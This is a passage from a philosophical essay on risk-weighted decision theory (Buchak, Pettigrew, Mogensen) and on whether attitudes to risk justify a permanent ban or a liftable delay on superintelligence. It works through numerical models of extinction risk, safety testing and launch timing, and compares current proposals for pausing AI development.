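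Buchak argues that we can't treat people alive today as a sample of humanity and use their attitudes to risk for everyone. A small group can decide for a larger one only if the larger group authorizes it or resembles it in the right way. Future people haven't authorized us, and they are too distant for us to assume that they resemble us.

Her argument gives only limited support to a permanent ban, for two reasons. She assumes that policy should take account of people in the fairly near future, "say, 200 years or so", but the ban is meant to last for ever. She also says that her argument doesn't settle what to do when a policy might be wonderful for present people, who are willing to take risks, and terrible for future people. Many dangerous technologies could have both effects.

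### The roped hikers

Pettigrew agrees that caution deserves extra weight, but thinks Buchak's default is too strong. Under her principle, you could not take a risk for an acquaintance if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that he was extremely cautious. Pettigrew thinks that if he did turn out to be that cautious, he might wish you had chosen differently but could hardly say that you had wronged him.

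Pettigrew's own principle starts from a story about eight hikers roped together on a snow-covered mountain. The leader reaches a dangerous stretch where climbing back down would be nearly impossible. If she falls, she will drag the others with her and they will all be seriously injured. The weather is changing, and she has no time to ask them what they want. She knows they agree about how good the summit would be, how bad the injuries would be and how likely a fall is. Even so, five would go on and three would turn back, because their attitudes to risk differ. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, although most of the hikers would go on.

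Pettigrew concludes that a person choosing for a group should combine the attitudes of its members, with extra weight for the more cautious ones. If she is unsure of their attitudes, she should also consider how likely each one is. The rule applies only to decisions that might harm somebody. For example, if one holiday destination is sure to be very good and another might be either good or wonderful, you may pick the gamble for a cautious friend, because the worst result is still a good holiday. Cautious people also don't get a veto. Pettigrew thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though a reasonable person could be cautious enough to oppose them.

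One method that Pettigrew suggests is to take a weighted average of everyone's risk functions:

r_G = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₙrₙ

The weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for more cautious people. Imagine a population divided like the hikers, in which five eighths are risk-neutral and three eighths have a k of 2.585. With g at 0.5, the risk-neutral people alone would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction, and the cautious ones alone up to 24%. A plain average of their risk functions gives a break-even probability of about 38%. Counting each cautious person double lowers it to about 33%. Pettigrew doesn't say how much extra weight the cautious should get, so in this example his principle could put the threshold for a ban anywhere between 24% and 38%.

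We also don't know who will exist in the future. Pettigrew argues that if you would refuse a risk on behalf of each possible population, you should refuse it when you don't know which one you will affect. He expects every possible population to include many risk-averse people, and so to have a cautious combined attitude to risk.

#### Whether the hikers show a duty of caution

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people will think the leader should turn back, but suggest that these people have in mind a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to those who haven't consented. This explanation also fits cases that Pettigrew's principle handles badly. A surgeon may perform a risky operation that is likely to help a patient who has agreed to it, without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation if the patient might be very cautious. You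 may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, because the gift can't harm them, but Pettigrew has to add a special exception for harmless gambles to allow this.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also ask why other people's attitudes to risk should bind us. In Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk is her own judgment about how to pursue her goals, and it need not reflect what is good for her. If it doesn't, someone who wants to benefit her has little reason to adopt it, unless he is her legal proxy or elected representative. The exception for representatives is relevant because governments would probably decide whether to ban a technology. But governments represent their present citizens, so the exception doesn't cover people who haven't been born.

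Even if everyone's attitude to risk should count, they see no reason to give priority to cautious attitudes. We could use the average of all reasonable attitudes, or prefer one option to another only when every reasonable attitude favors it. Under the second rule, if g is 0.5 and the chance of extinction is between 24% and 50%, neither building the technology nor banning it would be better than the other.

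It would be a mistake to think that the explanation from consent removes the case for a ban.

Anyone who builds a technology with a 10% chance of killing everybody exposes billions of people to a danger that most of them never agreed to. If the duty not to do this is real, it counts against building the technology whatever anyone's k is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that the duty explains the intuition better than Pettigrew's principle does, not that it is real.

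### When the choice changes who will exist

People's attitudes to risk depend partly on how they grow up, and large decisions also affect who is born. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate the resulting problem with a woman deciding when to have a child. A child born in her turbulent twenties would be equally likely to have a very happy life or a very unhappy one, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in her stable thirties, would certainly have a satisfying life, but would grow up to love risk.

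Suppose the very happy life is worth 10, the satisfied one 2 and the very unhappy one −10. Suppose also that the cautious child has a k of 2 and the bold one has a k of 0.5. A k below 1 gives extra weight to good outcomes.

| Option | Value at the cautious child's k | Value at the bold child's k |
|---|---|---|
| Child in her twenties | −5 | 4.1 |
| Child in her thirties | 2 | 2 |

Whether she has the child in her twenties or waits, she will have made the wrong choice by the attitude to risk of the person she affects. A child born in her twenties will be cautious, which favors waiting, while a child born later will be bold, which favors not waiting.

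An obvious fix is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if she chose it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer with a second case, in which a couple will have a child with the same even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever they live. The child would grow up cautious in a quiet suburb and bold in a hectic city. The suburb is slightly more pleasant, so suppose it adds 1 to the value of either life. The suburb is worth −4 by the suburban child's attitude to risk, and the city is worth about 4.1 by the city child's. The fix therefore favors the city, although either life would be better in the suburb.

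A ban could raise a similar problem. Suppose that a civilization that bans the technology teaches its children caution, so that they have a k of 2, while one that builds it raises risk-neutral children. With g at 0.5 and a 40% chance of extinction, the cautious children would approve of the ban and the risk-neutral ones would approve of building the technology. We therefore could not use their attitudes to choose between the two decisions.

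### Each person's prospects or the total

Mogensen argues that Pettigrew combines people's attitudes in the wrong way. Pettigrew first adds up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then applies a single risk function to the totals. Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes means first using each person's own risk function to work out how good the gamble is for her, and then adding up the results. The order makes a difference for risk-averse people, though not for a risk-neutral group who agree about the probabilities.

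Mogensen's demonstration uses the Allais tickets, with two people who share the same attitude to risk and get the same benefit from money.

| Gamble | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| E | Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| F | Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| F | Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

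With the same values as before (0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes) and a k of 2, gamble E is worth 0.9901 to Afryea and 0.0121 to Beom-seok. Gamble F is worth 1 to her and 0.02 to him, so both prefer F. But the two gambles produce the same total whichever ticket comes up: 1 on tickets 1–89, 3 on tickets 90–99 and 1 on ticket 100. Any rule that depends only on totals therefore rates E and F as equally good.

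Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes, if it means anything, should lead us to choose F. Choosing for someone by our own attitude instead of hers resembles paternalism, because we act for her sake while replacing her judgment with ours. It may even be harder to defend than ordinary paternalism, since we don't claim to know better than she does. But a consequentialist, who judges acts only by how good their outcomes are, has no reason to prefer F, and so can't adopt the rule that respect seems to require. This is a serious problem for Pettigrew's argument, which is aimed at consequentialists.

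In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), Jacob Nebel had already raised a related objection to Buchak's work on fairness, that her method can override what everybody prefers. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh construct a nearly identical pair of policies, E and F, and draw the opposite lesson to Mogensen's. E and F have the same chances of producing the same pattern of benefits, and differ only in who gets which benefit. If a government made a third person worse off to get F instead of E, it is hard to see how it could justify this to her. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore think the best response is to deny that people's attitudes to risk reflect what is good for them.

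#### Pettigrew's replies

Pettigrew had anticipated the complaint that his method can override a unanimous preference. He describes a choice for Ann, who is risk-neutral, and Bob, who is risk-averse, with a k of 1.4. Under option A, Ann gains 12 if a fair coin lands heads and loses 8 if it lands tails, while Bob gets nothing. Under option B, Bob takes that gamble and Ann gets 1 for certain. Both prefer A, because the gamble is worth 2 to Ann and about −0.42 to Bob. But B produces a larger total however the coin lands, 13 instead of 12 or −7 instead of −8. Every plausible decision rule, including expected utility, will therefore choose B if the aim is the largest total. Pettigrew concludes that the conflict arises because people may have different attitudes to risk, not because of a fault particular to his method.

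Mogensen accepts the point about totals but thinks it misses his objection, which is that a duty based on respect for other people's attitudes can't permit us to override a unanimous preference in a case like E and F. He doesn't claim that we must never override one.

Pettigrew answered an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). He points out that utilitarianism already leaves a similar question open about probabilities. Suppose that Asa thinks a stock index has a 50% chance of rising, Bea thinks it has a 25% chance, and both views are reasonable on the same evidence. A utilitarian choosing a bet for them knows what to aim at, but utilitarianism doesn't settle whose probability to use. She may reasonably pick one that she can justify to both of them, without giving up her view of what is valuable. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of attitudes to risk. We must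 justify to people the risk function we use, but not the final choice. If they protest that they all preferred the other option, we can reply that they were thinking of their own welfare and we were thinking of everyone's.

Mogensen gives two answers. First, if no reasonable risk function is better than another as a means to good results, a pure consequentialist should conclude that we may use any of them. A duty to use the one that fits the people we affect must come from somewhere else, such as an ideal of respect. Second, the justification seems empty in the case of E and F. Someone who chose E could tell Afryea and Beom-seok that E was tied with F as the best option by their shared risk function. But that would have been true for any risk function, so it is no evidence that she took theirs into account.

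Mogensen's second answer is more damaging, but it depends on a case in which one person's gain is another's loss, whereas in an extinction everyone alive shares the same fate. If each person now alive has the same amount at stake, adding up their individual valuations gives the same answer as Pettigrew's average of their risk functions. In the population split five eighths to three eighths, both methods give a break-even of about 38%. The dispute therefore makes little difference to the case for a ban if we consider only people who already exist.

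### People who may never exist

To calculate what a gamble is worth to someone, we need to know how well off she is in each outcome. If building the technology leads to extinction, a person who would have been born next century never exists, so she has no level of welfare in that outcome. Mogensen concludes that her risk-weighted prospects, and any sum that includes them, are undefined.

Some philosophers would give a possible person a welfare of zero in outcomes where she never lives. In the example with a 40% chance of extinction, building would then be worth 0.36 to her if her k is 2 and her good life is worth 1. Mogensen finds it incredible to give her a welfare of zero, because he thinks that someone who doesn't exist has no level of welfare, just as she has no height or weight.

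Another option is to consider each person's prospects assuming she exists, and then apply the risk function again to the populations that might exist. Mogensen shows, with an example from Timothy Luke Williamson, that this can go badly wrong. In the example, three states of the world are equally likely and everyone has a k of 2. A dash means that the person never exists.

| Gamble | Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
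|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| G | Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| G | Csaba | 0 | 0 | – |
| H | Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| H | Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| H | Csaba | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gambles differ only in state 3, where Csaba has a life worth living under H and no life under G. Under G, each state has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, so G is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67. Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the method first works out what those two states together are worth to each person. Afryea and Beom-seok each face an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba faces an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, compared with 10 under G, and H is worth about 4.56. Adding a good life has made the gamble look much worse, only because of how the method groups the states.

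This approach also has a curious result when we apply it to a ban. Suppose a future person will exist only if the technology works. Assuming she exists, her prospects if we build it are excellent and certain, so her caution gives us no reason to avoid extinction on her behalf. Future people's caution could still give us a reason to avoid a long, miserable future, because they would exist in it and suffer.

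We could instead count only the attitudes of people who are certain to exist whatever we do, and treat the rest of the future as an impersonal matter to which nobody's attitude to risk applies. Mogensen finds this perfectly reasonable. But it makes respect for people's attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future, where Buchak and Pettigrew wanted to apply it.

### What is known about people's attitudes

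Pettigrew says most people are risk-averse and cites three works: a 1979 chapter by MacCrimmon and Larsson on the axioms of expected utility, a 2001 article by Rabin and Thaler on risk aversion, and Oliver's 2003 experiment with health outcomes. In Oliver's experiment, 14 of 38 people made the Allais choices, so it is weak evidence that most people have a k well above 1. Buchak says her limit is far more cautious than most people are.

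Studies of how people trade off years of life may be more useful. Bostrom's estimate from them corresponds to a k of about 1.35 in the simple model. With g at 0.5, a person with that k would accept up to about a 40% chance of extinction, compared with 24% at Buchak's limit. If we used attitudes like these instead of Buchak's default, the case for a ban would be considerably weaker.

Recent surveys about AI mostly don't measure attitudes to risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Voters who called extinction likely but didn't prioritize AI might accept the risk, but they might equally think that nobody can do anything about it, or have given an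 answer that they don't take very seriously.

The other surveys have a similar limit. They measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, or whether it occurs to them at all, but they don't measure what p people would accept. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed public awareness of the danger from AI since December 2022, asks people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts respondents as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, but people who go to a talk about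 that book are hardly typical of the public.

Even a survey of what chance of extinction people would accept could not reveal their attitude to risk without further questions. Suppose the typical answer was 5%. In the simple model, a person who gives that answer has 0.95^k = g. If she is risk-neutral, she must think a restrained civilization is worth 95% as much as a flourishing one. If she is as risk-averse as Buchak considers reasonable, she must think it is worth about 88% as much. If she thought it was worth only half as much, her k would have to be about 13.5, far beyond Buchak's limit. A low answer would therefore suggest that people think a ban gives up little, or that they refuse to trade extinction against benefits at all, but it would not be good evidence of a high k. It also would not settle what future people would accept.

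### If only people now alive counted

If we leave out future people, the loss of all later generations no longer counts against building the technology, and a billion-year flourishing future no longer counts in favor of it. A long miserable future counts only for the years that people alive today would live through. There is also much less reason to use Buchak's default, because we can ask living people what risks they would take.

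The case for a ban then depends mainly on how much the technology would benefit people alive today. In Bostrom's example, success raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Even someone with a k of 2.585 should accept up to about a 75% chance of death for that, if she values each year equally. If success raised it only to 60 years, she should accept up to about 15%, and a risk-neutral person should accept up to 33%. At a 10% chance of extinction, the most cautious reasonable person would want a ban only if success would raise her remaining life expectancy to less than about 52 years. On this basis, risk aversion can support a ban only if the danger is high or the benefits to the living are modest.

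The objection about consent is stronger. People alive today are like the hikers on the rope, since they could be harmed and haven't agreed to the risk. This objection doesn't depend on their k or on how good the distant future might be. It isn't conclusive, because a ban would also deny treatment to patients who would gladly take the risk, and because almost no government action has everyone's consent. It also supports a permanent ban less than it supports not building the technology now, because people might agree to the risk later.

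## Permanent bans compared with delays that can be lifted

People who refuse a risk today may accept it later, if researchers have made the technology safer or learned more about how dangerous it is. A permanent ban is therefore justified only if it is better than both building now and waiting. Most proposals to stop advanced AI would delay it rather than ban it permanently.

### What the current proposals ask for

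Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to proposing a permanent ban, since their treaty has no end date. But on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they say that nobody should build superintelligence "at least in anything like today's world", which leaves open building it under different conditions. Bostrom notes that they also suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to help humanity through the transition to superintelligence, which would serve no purpose if humanity never built it.

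The October 2025 statement also asks for a prohibition that can end. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, which calls it a moratorium. Hardin reports a poll released with the statement, in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll shows majority support for a delay, but not how many people would want a ban to continue after scientists agreed.

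The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 asks for less. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces the full text, which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The signatories disagree about how far such tools should be used to slow development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban", while a colleague promised to fight to make sure that "we don't pause forever".

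Soares thinks the letter is too soft. He says that if experts disagreed about a bridge as much as they do about AI, the authorities would close the bridge immediately. But authorities usually close a dangerous bridge until engineers have repaired or replaced it.

In September 2026, state legislators asked the leading laboratories to agree on a slower pace until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems (New York State Assembly, 2026). None of these proposals would require humanity to give up superintelligence permanently, although a treaty with no end date could last as long as a permanent ban.

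### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Suppose the technology has a 40% chance of being deadly and a 60% chance of being safe, and a restrained civilization is worth 0.5. Suppose also that a perfect test will soon reveal whether the technology is deadly. Humanity can build it now, ban it permanently now, or wait for the test and then decide.

| Option | If safe (60%) | If deadly (40%) | Expected utility | REU at k = 2 |
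|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Permanent ban now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wait for the test | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Waiting is the best option for a risk-neutral person, who would accept a loss of up to 0.2 units from the delay. A person with a k of 2 also prefers to wait. She has no reason to choose the permanent ban, because waiting gives the same result if the technology is deadly and a better one if it is safe.

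The example assumes that the test is perfect and that humanity acts on the result. The assumption of a perfect test matters less to a risk-neutral person. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected utility should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. At worst, the evidence doesn't change her choice. Good's result does not hold for REU.

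### Refusing a free test

Buchak accepts that her rule sometimes allows a person to turn down free information, as Rhoda did in the Allais case. The same can happen with a ban. Suppose the danger is still 40% and the value still 0.5, but the test passes two thirds of safe technologies and a quarter of deadly ones. The chance of a pass is then 50%, and a technology that passes has a 20% chance of being deadly.

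A person with a k of 2 who saw a pass would value building at 0.8², or 0.64, and would build. After a fail she would keep the ban. Before the test, then, she faces a 10% chance of extinction, a 50% chance of a restrained civilization and a 40% chance of a flourishing one. She values that at

0.9² × 0.5 + 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.485

The risk-averse person values an immediate permanent ban at 0.5, so she prefers it to a free test. She would give up as much as 0.015 units to stop her later self from building. A risk-neutral person values the same test at 0.65 and building without it at 0.60.

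This is because REU weights the same danger differently before and after the test. Beforehand, the 10% chance of extinction gets a weight of 19% and the 40% chance of a flourishing future gets 16%. After a pass, the chances are 20% and 80%, and their weights are 36% and 64%.

This is a weak argument for binding oneself permanently. It works only for tests that would pass between about 21% and 41% of deadly technologies. If the test passed fewer, she would want to take it. If it passed more, she would not build even after a pass, so the test could do her no harm. A permanent ban also rules out using any better test devised later. If she thought there was more than about a 9% chance that the test would turn out to be perfect, she would keep the choice open.

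The same attitude can also make her build too quickly. Suppose the chance that the technology is deadly is only 20%, and the test passes three quarters of safe technologies and half of deadly ones. At k = 2, building at once is worth 0.64 to her. Testing first is worth 0.585, since she would ban the technology if it failed the test. So she refuses the test and builds.

Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2020) that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the aim is to form accurate beliefs. Their examples could equally be a reason to doubt Buchak's rule. If a civilization bound itself with a permanent ban, one generation would prevent a better-informed one from acting on values and an attitude to risk that they share. It would be hard to explain to the later generation why the earlier one's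 view should prevail.

### How long it is worth waiting

In his paper on timing, Bostrom asks how long to wait when safety research reduces the danger each year. His models include only people now alive. Each year of delay is therefore a loss, because about one in forty of them dies before the technology can extend their lives.

The best moment to launch is when one more year of research would no longer reduce the danger by enough to make up for the deaths. In Bostrom's basic model, this happens when the chance of extinction has fallen to

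(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the danger. If the danger falls by 1% a year, people should launch once it is below about 69%. That threshold drops to about 19% if the danger falls by 10% a year, and to about 3% if it falls by 50% a year. The table shows some of the resulting delays.

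| Yearly fall in the danger | 5% danger at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

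The longest waits occur when the danger starts very high and falls slowly. If research reduces the danger quickly, the wait is short, and if research achieves almost nothing, waiting usually has little benefit. Never launching is best only when the danger is 99% and doesn't fall at all, since that is above the 97% break-even for launching now or never. With any steady progress, launching eventually becomes the best choice in the model.

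If the future is discounted by 3% a year and research makes no progress, never launching is the best choice when the danger is 50% or more. If the danger starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best delay is 612 years. At the model's death rate, only about two in ten million of the people included in the model would still be alive by then, so for them the delay is almost the same as a permanent ban.

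#### What diminishing value changes

Bostrom models risk aversion by giving years of life a curvature of 0.26, in a version of the model where life after a successful launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, risk aversion lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the danger at launch from about 25% to about 21%. If the danger starts at 20%, risk aversion changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting about a year.

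Curvature never turns a launch into a permanent ban in the cases he tabulates, but it could in cases that fall between them. With no safety progress, his assumptions give a break-even danger of 72% without curvature and 61% with it. So if a person faced a 65% danger and had no hope of reducing it, curvature would switch her choice from launching to never launching. If she had hope of progress, her caution would give her a reason to wait longer.

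#### What tests add

A planner who commits to a fixed delay can't use anything people learn along the way. Bostrom therefore models a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Its starting danger is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. The planner runs a test each time research has cut the danger by another 20%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current danger.

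The planner does better with tests than with the best fixed delay in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. In one, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average danger at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, although the danger at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. The gains are small partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and rather insensitive. He adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, and a permanent ban would rule that out.

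Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished AI system to study, so he would rather pause between building it and deploying it widely. On that view, a ban on building could prevent the research that would justify lifting the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody can safely keep a superintelligence to study. If they are right, the evidence for lifting a ban has to come from weaker systems and from theory, and a conditional ban might last a very long time.

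#### Counting future generations

A delay of a few decades does much less harm if humanity's survival is what matters. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the danger that something else ends humanity first. Suppose other causes carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a successful launch removes them, and the danger of launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if people launch after about 38 years, when the danger of launching is about 1%. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the danger is about 19%.

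Waiting forever is the worst policy in such a model, because a constant yearly risk eventually kills everyone. Risk aversion doesn't change this, since with only two outcomes, survival and extinction, the policy with the better chance of survival is best for every k. But the calculation gives no value to the centuries a restrained civilization might enjoy before extinction. Someone who values them highly could still prefer a permanent ban if the danger of launching stayed high. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who value their own survival should accept more risk.

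### The danger of lifting a ban too soon

The best argument for a permanent ban is that governments may lift a temporary one for bad reasons. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledge that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Governments under similar competitive pressure might declare a technology safe because a rival seemed about to build it. A long pause could also make such a mistake worse. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending it could cause a sudden and more dangerous leap in AI.

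Even with the perfect test, governments might give way to pressure and let somebody build the technology regardless of the result. The table shows how high the chance of this must be before a permanent ban becomes better than a delay, again assuming that a restrained civilization is worth 0.5.

| Chance that the technology is deadly | k = 1 (risk-neutral) | k = 2 | k = 2.585 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Delay always better | 50% | 28% |
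| 70% | 43% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 11% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Here risk aversion does strongly favor permanence. If two people agree that a technology is 70% likely to be deadly and that governments have a 10% chance of giving way, the risk-neutral one would want a delay, while the one with a k of 2 would want a permanent ban. For a technology as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe superintelligence to be, even a small chance of governments giving way is enough to favor a permanent ban.

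The table assumes that a permanent ban would last forever. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has unlimited duration, and so has the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995, but a country can leave either with three months' notice. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that our civilization could successfully prohibit technology. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes him but suggests that delaying dangerous technologies by even several years could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

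Suppose the permanent ban has a 5% chance of collapsing, after which somebody builds the technology without a test. In the 70% case, a person with a k of 2 then prefers the delay unless the chance that governments give way is above about 12%, up from 6.6%. The pressure that would end a delay early would probably also break a permanent ban, so the two chances may be similar.

#### Which option has the better bad outcomes

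The worst likely result of a delay is extinction after a mistaken decision to build, while that of a permanent ban depends on how the ban binds later generations. A treaty they can leave doesn't bind them, but a ban that needed an authority nobody could remove would bring back the risk of lasting tyranny. In the 70% case, for a person with a k of 2, a 2% chance of a tyranny worth −1 would be about as bad as a 9% chance that governments give way during a delay. A delay needs enforcement too, so only the extra tyranny risk from making the ban permanent counts against a ban.

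A strict condition for ending the ban may offer much of the protection of a permanent one. The October 2025 statement requires both scientific consensus and public support. If pressure had an independent 10% chance of falsely producing each one, the chance of both would be 1%, well below the 6.6% at which a person with a k of 2 would prefer a permanent ban. In practice, a frightened country might persuade its scientists and its public at the same time, so the real figure would be higher.

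Strict conditions may also keep a ban in force after the danger has passed. Bostrom describes how a delay can continue without anyone deciding to make it permanent. A swimmer may keep putting off getting into cold water because the shock is immediate and the pleasure comes later. Delay could also continue even if everyone's preferences are consistent over time, provided that the people in charge and their successors are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but that a single world authority might postpone the launch indefinitely.

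Whether a permanent ban is worse than a delay on which governments might give way depends on a person's attitude to risk. In the 70% case, a ban that stays in place even if the test shows the technology to be safe leaves a risk-neutral person 0.15 units worse off than a delay that works perfectly. A 10% chance that governments give way leaves her only 0.035 units worse off. For a person with a k of 2, the permanent ban is the smaller loss, at 0.045 units compared with 0.068. She should want conditions for lifting the delay that are very hard to meet, while a risk-neutral person should worry more that nobody will ever meet them.
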